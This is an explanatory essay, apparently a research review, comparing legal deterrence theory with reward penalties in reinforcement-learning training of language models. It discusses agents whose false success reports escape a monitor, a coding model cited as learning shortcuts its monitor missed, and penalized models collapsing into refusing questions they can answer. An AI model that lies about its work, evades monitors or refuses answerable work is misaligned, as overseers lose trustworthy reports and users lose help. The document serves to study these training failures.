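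*TAP* compares a rising penalty, which is a method of this kind, with its own proposal, tail-aware post-training. The table shows how often the agents caused harm when a hazard was present.

| Benchmark and model | Before training | Standard GRPO | Adjustable multiplier | Tail-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTask, Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 66.5% |
| SafeTask, OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 97.2% | 81.6% |
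| SafeTask, Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 96.8% | 56.9% |
| Unauthorized actions, Qwen3-8B | 31.2% | 86.3% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized actions, OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 86.1% | 71.5% | 27.9% |
| Unauthorized actions, Gemma-3-4B | 50.6% | 98.6% | 67.6% | 25.4% |

Every agent was more harmful after training with the adjustable multiplier. The runs lasted only 20 or 40 steps, which may have been too few for the multiplier to grow, so this is weak evidence against the method in general.

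### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

Tail-aware training starts with the usual normalized advantage, *z*. It gives each answer a weight proportional to e<sup>−2*z*</sup>, with the weights in a group adding up to 1, and sets the new advantage to 1 − *G* × weight. Because the exponential grows fast, the worst answer in a group usually gets almost all the weight.

For a lone lie in a group of eight, the new advantage is 1.00 if the monitor misses it and −6.87 if the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches one lie in five, the average advantage is −0.58, compared with 1.59 under standard GRPO. Lying becomes unprofitable once the monitor catches more than about 13 per cent of lies, down from 50 per cent. The size of the penalty still makes no difference in such a group, so a designer cannot use it to adjust this threshold, which depends on the group size and on the constant 2 in the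 exponent.

The method makes training behave as if the user disliked risk. *TAP* gives the example of a hazard that is present one time in ten and costs 1.5 points. The average loss is 0.15, so ordinary training should favour a check only if it costs less than that. With the same constant of 2, a risk-averse user would accept a cost of up to

½ log(0.9 + 0.1e<sup>3</sup>) ≈ 0.53.

Tail-aware training can therefore favour a precaution that fails the ordinary deterrence condition.

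It did much better on the unauthorized-action tasks than on SafeTask, probably because hazards were more common in the unauthorized-action training, which made groups without a catastrophe much rarer. Those groups penalize checking. Consider again the group of 32 episodes with one check and a hazard present one time in ten. If there is one catastrophe, it has an advantage of about −31 and the check has about 0.99. If there is none, the check has the lowest score and gets the −31. Averaged over all outcomes, a lone check has an advantage of −0.28, so training still discourages it. With two checks in the group, their average advantage is positive.

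Dividing by the standard deviation helps here. Without it, the same exponential weighting left Gemma's harm rate on SafeTask at 99.6 per cent, because the rewards in a group become more alike as training proceeds, which shrinks the extra weight on bad outcomes.

The agents became safer and still completed at least 94 per cent of the SafeTask tasks without a hazard, within about five percentage points of standard GRPO. But tail-aware training does worse when risk is worth taking. In a simulated choice between American shares and short-term government bills, agents trained this way almost always chose the bills, with an average return of 3.3 per cent instead of 12.2. The benefit also varied between models. For OLMo on SafeTask, telling the untrained model to check before changing data led to harm in 80.0 per cent of cases, slightly better than training. Only one of the tail-aware results is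 an average over several runs.

### Asking for confidence instead of abstention

A designer who wants to stop a model from guessing can leave the penalty out of training. Che and colleagues found that penalties for wrong answers remain unsafe even with mean-centred advantages. In full-model runs without the division, a small model's median probability of answering questions it knew fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps. When made to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. Once a model always abstains, it produces no correct answers for training to reinforce.

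Their alternative is to make the model answer every question during training and report a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The score is

2*Y* + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)²,

where *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is *q*, the expected score changes with *c* at the rate 2(*q* − *c*), so it is highest when the model reports *c* = *q*. The designer applies the penalty only after training, by withholding any answer whose confidence is below *λ*/(1 + *λ*). A penalty of 9 then means a threshold of 90 per cent, no matter how the training program treats large rewards. The designer can also change the threshold for different users without retraining.

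The term 2*Y* removes the incentive to give an answer the model knows is wrong and report zero confidence. Without the term, that strategy scores 1, while a model with a 40 per cent chance of being right averages 0.76 by reporting 40 per cent confidence. With the term, the honest attempt averages 1.56 and the deliberately wrong answer still scores 1.

In three runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of answerable questions on which confidence cleared the threshold rose from 47 per cent to between 78 and 81 per cent, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, that share reached 98 per cent and accuracy reached 94 per cent. Che and colleagues used a small added component to read confidence from the model's internal activity, so the results don't show that a model would state the same confidence in words. The questions were also all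 short trivia with known answers.

The same idea could work for the coding agent's reports. The agent would state the probability that its code works, and the monitor would score that probability against the test results. If the monitor tests only some groups of reports, the training program can give every report in an untested group the same reward. An unchecked lie then gains nothing, and an honest probability has the highest expected score as long as every group has some chance of being tested. The monitor should test all the reports in a group or none, so that the advantages don't depend on which reports happened to be tested. The training program should also use mean-centred advantages without dividing by the standard deviation, since Ye and colleagues showed that the division distorts scores of this kind.

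### Choosing a remedy

| Diagnosis | Remedy in law | Remedy in training | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority or monitor catches too few offences | More audits | A better monitor, or more random checks | Checking is expensive, and of little use if a caught offender has almost nothing to lose |
| An undetected lie pays too well | Tax deducted from wages; better prospects for honest claimants | *pr*/*b* above 1, with a generous start and a real checker | Some weak claims succeed; honest answers need evidence |
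| The offender's assets or the reward range are too small | Minimum assets, insurance, bonds, wage premiums | A lower floor on rewards; ending the episode | Poorer people are shut out; training may become less stable |
| Payment cannot be made any larger | Prison, vicarious liability, regulation in advance | A penalty added after normalization; automatic evidence | Prison is expensive; the added penalty needs careful tuning |
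| Division by the standard deviation hides the size of the penalty | No equivalent | Mean-centred advantages, or separate normalization with a weight on honesty | The designer must control the scale of updates or choose the weight |
| The average reward favours taking a rare but serious risk | Regulation in advance | More weight on the worst outcomes | Lower average reward |
| Penalties for errors make the model guess or abstain too often | No equivalent | A scored confidence report, with the threshold applied after training | The answers used for training need reliable checking |

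## What goes wrong when a penalty is very large

Lowering the floor on rewards, or adding prison to a fine, increases what an offender can lose. The deterrence condition sets a minimum penalty but no maximum. Lawmakers and designers often deliberately set a maximum anyway, because very large penalties cause harm of their own.

### Risk and unequal wealth

Becker's case for large, rare fines treats a fine as a transfer that costs society almost nothing. This is not true if people dislike risk and some of them offend anyway. Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, points out that these offenders face a small chance of a ruinous loss. They would pay more than the expected fine to avoid that risk, and the difference is a loss to society because nobody receives it.

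In one of his examples (taking his units as thousands of pounds), everyone has £12,000 and each offence does £1,000 of harm. Nine people in ten would gain £100 from offending, and the tenth would gain £1,000. The cost of detection rises so steeply that only the first group is worth deterring. The largest possible fine is about £11,900, but the best fine is £9,840.

| Fine | Detection probability needed | Expected fine | Cost of risk to each offender | Cost of detection per head of population |
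|---|---|---|---|---|
| £11,900 | 0.44% | £52 | £48 | 15p |
| £9,840 | 0.60% | £59 | £41 | 51p |

One person in ten offends, so the lower fine reduces the cost of risk by about 67p per head of population and adds 36p to the cost of detection. The argument counts offenders' anxiety as a loss to society, which not everyone would accept. It also fails when deterring everyone costs little. Kaplow shows that the largest possible fine is then best, because nobody pays it. He doubts that risk can explain very small fines, since raising them slightly would add almost no risk.

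Differences in wealth are another reason for moderation. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals*, show that the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest people, and may be below the wealth of most, when rich and poor offenders are equally likely to be caught. If an offence does £1,000 of harm and the authorities catch one offender in five, someone who owns £4,000 faces an expected fine of at most £800. With a fine of £100,000, a rich person's expected fine would be £20,000, which would deter them from an act worth £15,000 to them, far more than the harm it does. A £5,000 fine would make the rich person's expected fine equal to the harm. A £100,000 fine would do the same if the authorities caught only one offender in a hundred, but the poorer person's expected fine would then be just £40.

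This argument depends on some offences doing more good than harm, so it gives little reason to avoid a heavy penalty for lies that a designer wants to prevent altogether.

### Reluctant courts and wrongful convictions

In Becker's model, the government chooses the fine and the probability of detection separately. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, argues that the two are linked when courts must find guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A wrongful conviction is worse when the punishment is heavier, so courts become less likely to convict as the penalty rises. If raising a fine from £1,000 to £10,000 cuts the chance of conviction from 50 to 4 per cent, the expected fine drops from £500 to £400. Imposing the maximum penalty for every offence may therefore encourage crime, and Andreoni concludes that fines should rise with the seriousness of the offence.

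Juries have been less willing to convict when the punishment was severe. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) studied trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, from 1772 to 1871. England abolished the death penalty for some offences before others, so they could compare offences that still carried it with offences that no longer did. According to the American Economic Association's *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018), abolition raised the chance of conviction by 22 percentage points. In 1776 the American Revolution stopped Britain from shipping convicts across the Atlantic. That punishment fell from 75 per cent of sentences to none, and the chance of conviction rose by about 5 points. The second estimate is weaker because it only compares the periods before and after the change. Both effects lasted. But these juries were deciding whether to send people to their deaths or into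 exile, and juries might be less reluctant to impose a large fine.

This reluctance caps the effective penalty. In *Optimal Magnitude & Probability of Fines when Courts Dislike Punishment*, Garoupa considers a crime that causes 100 of harm and carries a maximum fine of 2,000. Punishing 5 per cent of offenders would make the expected fine equal the harm. If courts refuse to impose more than 500, matching the harm would require punishing 20 per cent. But detection is expensive, and Garoupa finds that the best probability of punishment could be below 10 per cent, which would leave the expected fine at less than half the harm.

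Courts also punish some innocent people, and a larger fine makes each mistake worse. If *e* is the chance of fining an honest person, honesty has an expected cost of *ef*, so the deterrence condition becomes

(*p* − *e*)*f* > *g*.

A tax office might fine 20 per cent of cheats and, by mistake, 1 per cent of honest taxpayers. If 50 of 1,000 taxpayers cheat, it fines ten cheats and nine or ten honest people. When cheating saves £1,000, any fine above about £5,300 deters it. A fine of £100,000 would deter it too, but honest taxpayers would lose £1,000 each on average, as much as a cheat saves. Some of them would give up the taxed business to avoid that risk.

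### Noisy updates and false alarms

A rare but very large penalty makes training updates noisy. Each row of the next table has an expected penalty of 2 points, so a false report that gains 1 point if it escapes detection earns −1 on average. The standard deviation of its reward is *f*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). The last column gives the number of lies needed for the standard error of their average reward to fall to half a point.

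| Detection probability | Penalty | Standard deviation of the reward | Chance that ten lies all escape | Lies needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 0.1% | 16 |
| 20% | 10 | 4 | 11% | 64 |
| 1% | 200 | 20 | 90% | about 1,600 |

In the last row, nine in ten of the batches that contain ten lies reinforce lying, and the tenth produces a very large correction. Many training programs limit the size of each update, which shrinks that correction but leaves the small pushes towards lying intact. A designer may have good reason to clip rewards to keep training stable, even though clipping weakens deterrence.

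False alarms set an upper limit on the useful penalty. Imagine that the coding agent has finished its task and that the monitor wrongly flags a share *e* of true reports of success. A true report then earns 1 − *ef* on average, while a vague report that claims nothing earns 0. A true report is worth making only if *f* is below 1/*e*, and a false one is not worth making only if *f* is above 1/*p*. The penalty therefore has to satisfy

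1/*p* < *f* < 1/*e*.

If the monitor catches 20 per cent of lies and flags 2 per cent of true reports, any penalty between 5 and 50 works. If it flags 10 per cent of true reports, the range shrinks to between 5 and 10. If the penalty is above the range, the agent learns to claim nothing even when it has succeeded. When the monitor flags true and false reports equally often, no penalty can deter lies without also deterring true reports.

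Penalizing detected dishonesty can also teach a model to hide it. For example, Jiang and colleagues trained a coding model that learned to write shortcuts its monitor missed.

### Training runs with penalties from 0 to 20

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model had to identify each of five to seven people as a knight or a knave, or say "I don't know". Each run used a different penalty *λ* for a wrong answer. The researchers used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO with mean-centred advantages, so normalization did not cap the penalty.

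| Penalty *λ* | Wrong answers | Abstention on easier puzzles | Abstention on harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 15% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1, 2 and 5 | Below 2% | 5–10% | 60–95% |
| 10 | Below 1% | About 10%, after a peak of 97% | Over 95% |
| 20 | None | 100% | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from the smallest penalty. At *λ* = 10, the model abstained on 97 per cent of the easier puzzles around step 80 but recovered by step 300. At *λ* = 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

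With a penalty of 20, a model can do better than always abstaining. Under Chow's rule, a model should answer only when it is more than about 95 per cent confident, and the model trained at *λ* = 10 was right over 99 per cent of the time when it answered. Scored with a penalty of 20, that model averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, while a model that always abstains gets 0. The larger penalty therefore kept the model from learning a better strategy that it could learn under a smaller penalty.

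A second penalty may have contributed. Badly formatted answers, including ones that ran too long, were penalized half of *λ*. At *λ* = 20, a long attempt at a hard puzzle could lose 10 points for running out of space, a risk that a short "I don't know" avoids.

The same team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics problems and saw no such collapse at penalties up to 10, but caution became expensive:

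| Penalty *λ* | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed about five wrong answers for each right answer lost. Raising it from 1 to 10 removed only one more wrong answer for every seven right answers lost, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

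Mohamadi and colleagues recovered many of the lost answers by passing each question a model abstained on to a model trained with a smaller penalty. A chain from the *λ* = 10 model down to the *λ* = 1 model got 88.5 per cent of the mathematics problems right and 6.9 per cent wrong. The chain also brought back the errors, so it did little better than the *λ* = 1 model alone.

### How a model stops answering

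Che and colleagues explain how a penalty for errors can silence a model even on questions it can answer. Let *a* be the probability that the model answers a question, *v* the log-odds of answering and *v*<sub>0</sub> their value before training. A small change in *v* changes *a* by *a*(1 − *a*) times as much. If answering has an expected reward of *m*, the combined push on *v* from the reward and the KL term is

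*a*(1 − *a*)[*m* − *β*(*v* − *v*<sub>0</sub>)].

The bracket is zero at the point given by the log-odds formula, where the reward and the KL term balance. The factor in front of the bracket determines how fast training moves towards that point, and this factor is close to zero when the model rarely answers. The next table tracks an easy question with *m* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.05, for a model that answered 90 per cent of the time before training.

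| Current answer rate | Push from the reward | Pull from the KL term |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.027 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 0.01% | 0.00005 | 0.00006 |

The reward and the KL term both favour answering, but both have almost no effect by the last row. The reward affects only the responses that the model samples, and a model that has stopped answering produces no right answers to reinforce. The KL term usually averages over the trained model's own responses, so answers that the model has stopped giving hardly count. Averaging over the original model's responses instead would keep pushing the model back towards answering, and would hold the answer rate above a floor roughly proportional to *β*.

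This explains why a silent model stays silent. In the theory of Che and colleagues, a model becomes silent only if three conditions hold. First, answering every question must lose points on average, which happens when the model's average chance of being right is below Chow's threshold. Second, the questions must share a confidence signal with a limited range, so that learning not to answer hard questions also discourages the model from answering easy ones. Third, the model must be able to abstain during training. A model with separate log-odds for every question, for example, would not meet the second condition and would learn to answer the easy ones.

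Suppose the penalty is 9 and half the questions are easy and half are hard. The model gets 95 per cent of the easy questions right and 20 per cent of the hard ones. On average, answering earns 0.5 points on an easy question and loses 7 on a hard one, so answering everything loses 3.25 points per question. The best policy answers only the easy questions and averages 0.25. A model that always abstains averages 0, which is close to the best score and far better than where it began. The KL term barely discourages this. If the model originally answered 90 per cent of the time, always abstaining adds *β* × log 10 to the KL term, or about 0.12 points when *β* is 0.05. A developer who watches only the average reward will see it rise towards zero and may mistake the collapse for progress.

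Larger penalties make the first condition easier to meet. Answering everything loses points at *λ* = 1 if average accuracy is below 50 per cent, at *λ* = 10 if it is below 91 and at *λ* = 20 if it is below 95. The puzzle-solving model trained without a penalty was right about 84 per cent of the time, which is below the threshold at 10 and 20 but not at 1, 2 or 5. Abstention spread to nearly all the easier puzzles only at these two penalties, temporarily at 10 and permanently at 20. The match is only suggestive, because accuracy changed during training. On hard enough questions, even a penalty of 1 meets the condition. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 test of factual knowledge on which at least 33 of more than 36 public models scored below zero at that penalty.

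### The collapse in full language models

Che and colleagues used mean-centred advantages to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of trivia questions that it usually got right and questions that it usually got wrong. On 500 other questions that it had usually got right, its median probability of answering collapsed within ten steps and was still at most 0.00002 at step 8,000. This happened in all three runs, although the model retained the knowledge needed to answer.

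Che and colleagues traced the collapse to the reward signal from the hard questions. In a control experiment, they removed that signal and kept everything else the same, including the KL term and the random numbers. The median stayed at 1.000 throughout all three runs. They also measured the gradients, which determine the direction and size of each update. At the end of a collapsed run, the gradient from the reward was zero and the gradient from the KL term was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. At the same step in the matching control run, the reward gradient was 108.

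In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the collapse was temporary. This model began more cautiously, answering only 51 per cent of the questions it knew when it could abstain. But it had collapsed by step 10, and for roughly 6,000 steps it answered only about one question in 10,000. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900 it started answering again. By the end its median probability of answering was back to 1.0, but the mean was 0.65, so it still declined many questions it knew. The theory predicts such late recoveries and also that small differences in the model can delay them enormously, though few developers would train for thousands of steps in the hope of one.

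Because of the control, this is strong evidence for the mechanism, but the setting was artificial. Che and colleagues built the training mixture so that answering everything would lose points. The model also had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, whereas an ordinary chatbot can hedge or refuse partway through a reply. Both models were from the Qwen2.5 family. Scoring the model's reported confidence avoids the collapse because the model answers every question during training.

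### Too much reward for finding bugs

Even without an explicit penalty, rewards can make honesty too attractive relative to bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov found an upper limit on the ratio *pr*/*b* in their code-checking task, where *b* is the reward for the verdict "correct" and *r* is the reward for a proven verdict of "buggy". Reinforcing "buggy" on faulty programs also makes that verdict more likely on sound ones. Training on sound programs counteracts this, because there "correct" earns *b* and "buggy" earns nothing.

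If the model is equally undecided about both kinds of program and the effect carries over fully from one to the other, the push from the faulty programs is stronger when *pr* − *b* exceeds *b*, that is, when *pr*/*b* exceeds 2. Bottman and Oblomkov estimated the ceiling at 2.15 to 2.2 from gradients measured before training, then trained two code models at ratios above and below it.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder | Phi-3.5 |
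|---|---|---|
| Sound programs called correct, before training | 80% | 74% |
| Ratio of 2, after 100 steps | 79% | 78% |
| Ratio of 3, within 40 steps | 13% | 30% |
| Ratio of 3, after 100 steps | 45% | 52% |
| Faulty programs called buggy, ratio of 3, after 100 steps | 93% | 87% |

At a ratio of 3, the models wrongly reported bugs in about half of the sound programs, but someone who tested them only on faulty programs would have seen a great success. Penalizing every unproved verdict of "correct" would have the same effect as a larger *r*, because it lowers *b* and so raises the ratio.

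The range between too little reward for honesty and too much is narrow in this task. Bottman and Oblomkov estimate that honesty rises from the start of training only when the ratio exceeds about 2.1, just under the ceiling. Ratios between 1 and that level can still work, but honesty falls first. Leaving the sound programs out of training prevents that fall but makes the false reports worse. In one such run, at a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen model identified 92 per cent of faulty programs by step 10, but by step 30 it no longer called any sound program correct.

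Bottman and Oblomkov did only one run for each model at each ratio, so the ceiling's exact position is uncertain. It also varies between tasks. On the easier logic puzzles, the ceiling estimated from the gradients is near 4, above every ratio they tried, and even the highest ratios lowered the model's accuracy by only a point or two on conclusions that did follow from the rules.

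## How far the two kinds of limit are alike

An offender's wealth limits the size of a fine. In training, a reward range can limit the size of a penalty, and so can dividing rewards by their group's standard deviation. The parallel between law and training is mostly an inference. Shavell wrote about people and firms, and the machine-learning papers on normalization don't discuss limited liability, so applying either field's published results to the other is extrapolation.

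### What a cap does in both settings

Suppose a taxpayer who owns £2,000 could gain £1,000 by cheating, and a coding agent could gain 1 point from a false report. If the program clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1, the agent can lose 2 points when the monitor catches it. In both cases a caught liar can lose at most twice the gain, so the penalty deters lying only if the detection probability exceeds one half. Raising the nominal penalty tenfold would not increase either loss.

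The remedies are also the same. If detection stays at 20 per cent, deterrence requires either a gain below £400 (0.4 points in reinforcement learning) or a penalty cap above £5,000 (5 points).

A cap also affects injurers differently from a low detection rate. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that an injurer who often escapes liability expects to pay a fixed share of any harm, while one with few assets pays in full up to a limit. They show that the two take the same care only if care makes accidents less likely but not smaller, and doesn't use up money that victims could claim.

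For example, one lie may do £10,000 of harm and another £4,000, with the fine for each equal to the harm. A liar who owns only £3,000 and is always caught loses £3,000 for either lie. A rich liar who is caught 30 per cent of the time expects to lose £3,000 for the serious lie and £1,200 for the minor one, and so has a reason to prefer the minor one. Similarly, clipping can remove a model's reason to prefer a minor lie, whereas a monitor that misses 70 per cent of lies only weakens that reason.

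The legal limit most like reward clipping is probably a liability cap set by statute. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan give the example of the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which capped an onshore facility's liability at $350 million. Lawmakers can raise such a cap by changing a number, just as a designer can raise a clipping limit. The cap also stays the same when a company spends money on safety, even though that spending reduces the company's assets.

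### Rewards for honesty in place of fines

A fine can't leave a person with less than nothing, but zero has no special meaning in a reward function. Adding a constant *c* to every reward for a prompt also raises the group mean by *c*, so each answer's distance from the mean stays the same. If an honest admission earns 0, an undetected lie 1 and a caught lie −5, adding 5 changes these rewards to 5, 6 and 0, so none is negative, but the model's update is identical.

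Bottman and Oblomkov use this fact to rewrite a penalty for errors as a reward for abstaining. Rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*λ* for a mistake are equivalent to rewards of 1 + *λ*, *λ* and 0. Their small model answered 70.1 per cent of school mathematics problems correctly, so abstaining should become the better choice once *λ* exceeds a threshold of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. The model abstained on 1 to 3 per cent of problems after training at a quarter of this threshold, and on at least 99 per cent after training at four times the threshold. At 1.25 times the threshold, it still answered 94 per cent of problems because its accuracy improved during training.

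The equivalence holds only if every answer receives the constant the same number of times. On a long task, adding a constant at each step favours longer attempts.

With people, the same shift is expensive. Suppose a worker can raise the chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent by working harder, and would want £300 for the extra effort. The effort is worthwhile to them if success pays at least £1,000 more than failure. An employer could pay £500 for success and charge £500 for failure, which gives a worker who makes the effort £300 on average, just enough to cover it. If the worker has no money, the employer has to pay £1,000 for success and nothing for failure, which keeps the £1,000 difference but raises the average payment to £800.

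The employer may decide that the effort isn't worth paying for. If success is worth £2,000 to the employer, effort adds £600 of value and costs the worker £300. But the employer keeps £800 on average by paying for effort, and £1,000 on average by paying nothing and accepting a lower chance of success. Sappington studied this kind of problem in *Limited Liability Contracts* and found that a limit on penalties changes which contract the employer should prefer, even if the worker is indifferent to risk. In 1990 Robert Innes analysed contracts that limit both parties' losses. The best one can be "live or die", where the worker gets nothing below some level of output and everything above it.

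Training has no equivalent of the £500 that the employer pays because the worker has no money. This is because a model cannot refuse the contract, and the designer gives up nothing by awarding reward points.

### Rewards that can be rescaled

A designer can fit a large penalty into a narrow range by combining scaling with a shift. The table shows this for the coding agent with a penalty of 6 and a detection rate of 20 per cent.

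| Reward design | Honest admission | Undetected lie | Caught lie | Average reward for lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | −5 | −0.2 |
| Fitted to [−1, 1] | 0.67 | 1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Fitted to [0, 1] | 0.83 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Honesty has the higher average reward in every row, and it keeps that advantage as long as the monitor catches more than about 17 per cent of lies. Clipping to [−1, 1] required a rate above 50 per cent, and clipping to [0, 1] made deterrence impossible. A narrow reward range is therefore less of an obstacle to deterrence than poverty. The designer can usually compensate by raising the reward for an honest admission, though the smaller differences between rewards may also require a weaker KL term.

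A tax office cannot make such an adjustment for free. If it catches one cheat in four and each taxpayer owns £2,000, the expected fine is at most £500. To make cheating on a £1,000 tax bill unprofitable without more audits, it would have to cut the bill to less than £500. With 1,000 taxpayers, that would cost over £500,000 in revenue.

Rescaling the rewards does not change the limit from group normalization, because the division in that step cancels the rescaling. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that rewards of 0 and 1 give the same normalized advantages as rewards of −1 and 1.

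Dividing by a single number for the whole batch keeps penalties in proportion across groups. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that the sum of a group's squared advantages then depends on the variance of its rewards. That sum is 10,000 times as large for a group in which one answer loses 10 points for a serious lie as for a group in which one answer loses 0.1 for being too long. Lin and colleagues prove that a single divisor changes the length of the step but not its direction.

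A designer can also choose the learner's attitude to risk during training. Becker had to take offenders' attitudes as given, but *TAP* makes training risk-averse by setting one constant.

### When the update goes the wrong way

A judgment-proof offender who owns £2,000 and ignores a £100,000 fine still makes a sensible choice, because they are better off on average. Reward clipping is similar in that training favours whatever earns most after clipping. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, however, can move a model towards behaviour that earns less reward. The coding agent loses 1 point on average by lying but lies more after each update, so its average reward would fall as training continued.

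Bereket and Leskovec (2025) demonstrated this with forecasts in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They trained a simple simulated model to assign a probability between 1 and 99 per cent to events in 20 categories. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome. With the division, the model learned to forecast 99 per cent whenever an event was more likely than not, and 1 per cent whenever it was less likely. For an event with a true probability of 60 per cent, an honest forecast scores −0.67 on average and a forecast of 99 per cent scores −1.85, so a person who understood the scoring would never choose 99 per cent.

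They also trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to predict the results of gene experiments. Its forecasts missed the observed frequencies by an average of 29 percentage points with the division and about 4 points without it, while accuracy was almost the same. Ye and colleagues saw the same pattern in their larger model under two scoring rules.

Bereket and Leskovec explain the difference with a short proof. The average mean-centred advantage of an answer is (*G* − 1)/*G* times its true advantage, so it always has the right sign. The distortion from the division is small while the model's forecasts are spread out but grows as they converge on the true probability, whereas the limit set by a person's assets does not change in this way.

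Normalization can also enlarge a small penalty, whereas an offender's lack of money can only reduce the fine they pay. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents receive a small extra reward for predictions and a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions. When every attempt in a group fails the task, these two terms determine the whole update.

### Penalties that have not yet happened

A fine can deter people who have only read about it, even if no court has ever imposed it. Kaplow's argument for the largest possible fine when everyone is deterred depends on this, because in that case nobody ever pays the fine. A secret fine deters nobody until people learn of it. In training, a secret penalty works as well as an announced one, but only after the model has lied and the monitor has caught it.

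Suppose 5 per cent of an agent's answers are lies and the monitor catches one lie in five. Each answer then has a 1 per cent chance of being a caught lie, so the chance that a group of eight contains at least one is

1 − 0.99<sup>8</sup> ≈ 7.7 per cent.

The chance that the group contains at least one lie is 1 − 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or about 34 per cent. Roughly 26 groups in every 100 therefore contain at least one lie but none that is caught, and the size of the penalty has no effect on them.

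Some programs discard groups whose rewards are all equal and sample new ones. In this example, that would raise the share of groups with a caught lie to 23 per cent. But Che and colleagues prove that this filter leaves the average reward update per sampled answer unchanged, so it cannot correct an update that points in the wrong direction. The remaining groups contain a higher share of undetected lies as well as caught ones.

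With 64 prompts and eight answers to each, more than 99 per cent of batches contain a caught lie. But if only one answer in 1,000 is a lie, about 10 per cent do. In Bottman and Oblomkov's formula for mean-centred training, the push towards honesty is proportional to *h*(1 − *h*), where *h* is the chance of an honest answer. The push is nearly 50 times weaker when one answer in 1,000 is a lie than when one in 20 is. A penalty in training therefore has less and less effect as the lies disappear, unlike a standing threat, which keeps deterring people who have stopped offending.

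A penalty can still influence answers to prompts that have never produced a lie, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Bottman and Oblomkov found that, in four starting models, an update from one class of problems moved the verdicts on the other class 89 to 103 per cent as strongly as an update from within that class. This transfer depends on how similarly the model treats the two kinds of problem rather than on foresight, so it offers little assurance about a rare and serious lie unlike anything in the training data.

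### The effect of the other answers

A person who owns £2,000 can lose £2,000 whether or not other people pay their taxes, but in standard GRPO the penalty for one answer depends on the other answers in its group. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) gives an example that involves no dishonesty, in which a correct answer can receive a negative advantage because it is longer than equally correct answers in the group. The paper therefore sets the length penalty so that a top-scoring answer of average length doesn't receive a negative advantage.

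The choice of comparison group can also determine which behaviour training rewards. In the photograph task by Lin and colleagues, an agent that always guesses "smartphone" gets no credit if the program compares the answers to each version separately. If the program pools the answers to all three versions, each correct guess has an advantage of 1.41. Pooling lowered the share of sets the trained agent solved from 59.3 to 52.6 per cent.

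The programmer may not know how large the group is. The implementation in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* compares individual steps, so four attempts of up to 50 steps form a group of up to 200. The square-root bound would then be about 14 instead of 1.73.

Subtracting the group mean is usually harmless. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, explain that if each reward depends only on its own answer, the other rewards are independent of that answer and the subtraction doesn't change the average update. This is no longer true when a reward depends on the whole group. Suppose a monitor tries to catch lies by penalizing answers that contradict each other. In a group of two, a contradiction lowers both rewards by the same amount, so subtracting the mean removes the penalty.

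In a group of eight, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that the penalty keeps three-sevenths of the weight needed to maximize the group's average reward. This is a proportional reduction, not a cap, so multiplying the penalty by 7/3 restores the full weight, although no multiplier can do this in a group of two.

They tested the theory by training a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of human opinion on survey questions, with two answers per question. Ordinary mean-centred training raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, because the model converged on the majority answer. Their corrected method, which credits each answer with its effect on the whole group, lowered the error to 0.08.

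### The case for using the legal theory

The legal theory leads a designer to compare what a caught liar can lose with what an undetected liar gains, a simple check that is easy to overlook. It takes a few minutes and requires no training run. It reveals designs that cannot work, such as one that clips the penalty to −1 before adding it to a task reward of 1. It also discourages a designer from responding to a failed penalty by writing a larger one.

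Experiments published by Bottman and Oblomkov and by Jiang and colleagues support the comparison. Both teams' results fit the deterrence condition, though neither team set out to test a theory of law.

The legal literature also describes remedies that a designer might not think of, such as random audits and a larger stake in future rewards. These work in reinforcement learning too because they change the gain, the detection probability or the possible loss, and those three quantities determine whether an honest or a dishonest answer has the higher average reward.

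### The case that it misleads

The deterrence condition applies to someone who compares payoffs and chooses. Che and colleagues argue that a scoring rule can suit such a person and still have the opposite effect on a model that learns by small updates. In one of their simulations, with a penalty of 4.5 for wrong answers, the best policy would have answered 47 per cent of the questions, but the trained policy answered none. Neither a cap nor the division was responsible, because the penalty was the right size for a rational agent and the advantages were only mean-centred.

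Bottman and Oblomkov's lottery experiment supports the same conclusion. A theory that compares only expected payoffs at the start of training could not have distinguished the checker from the lottery.

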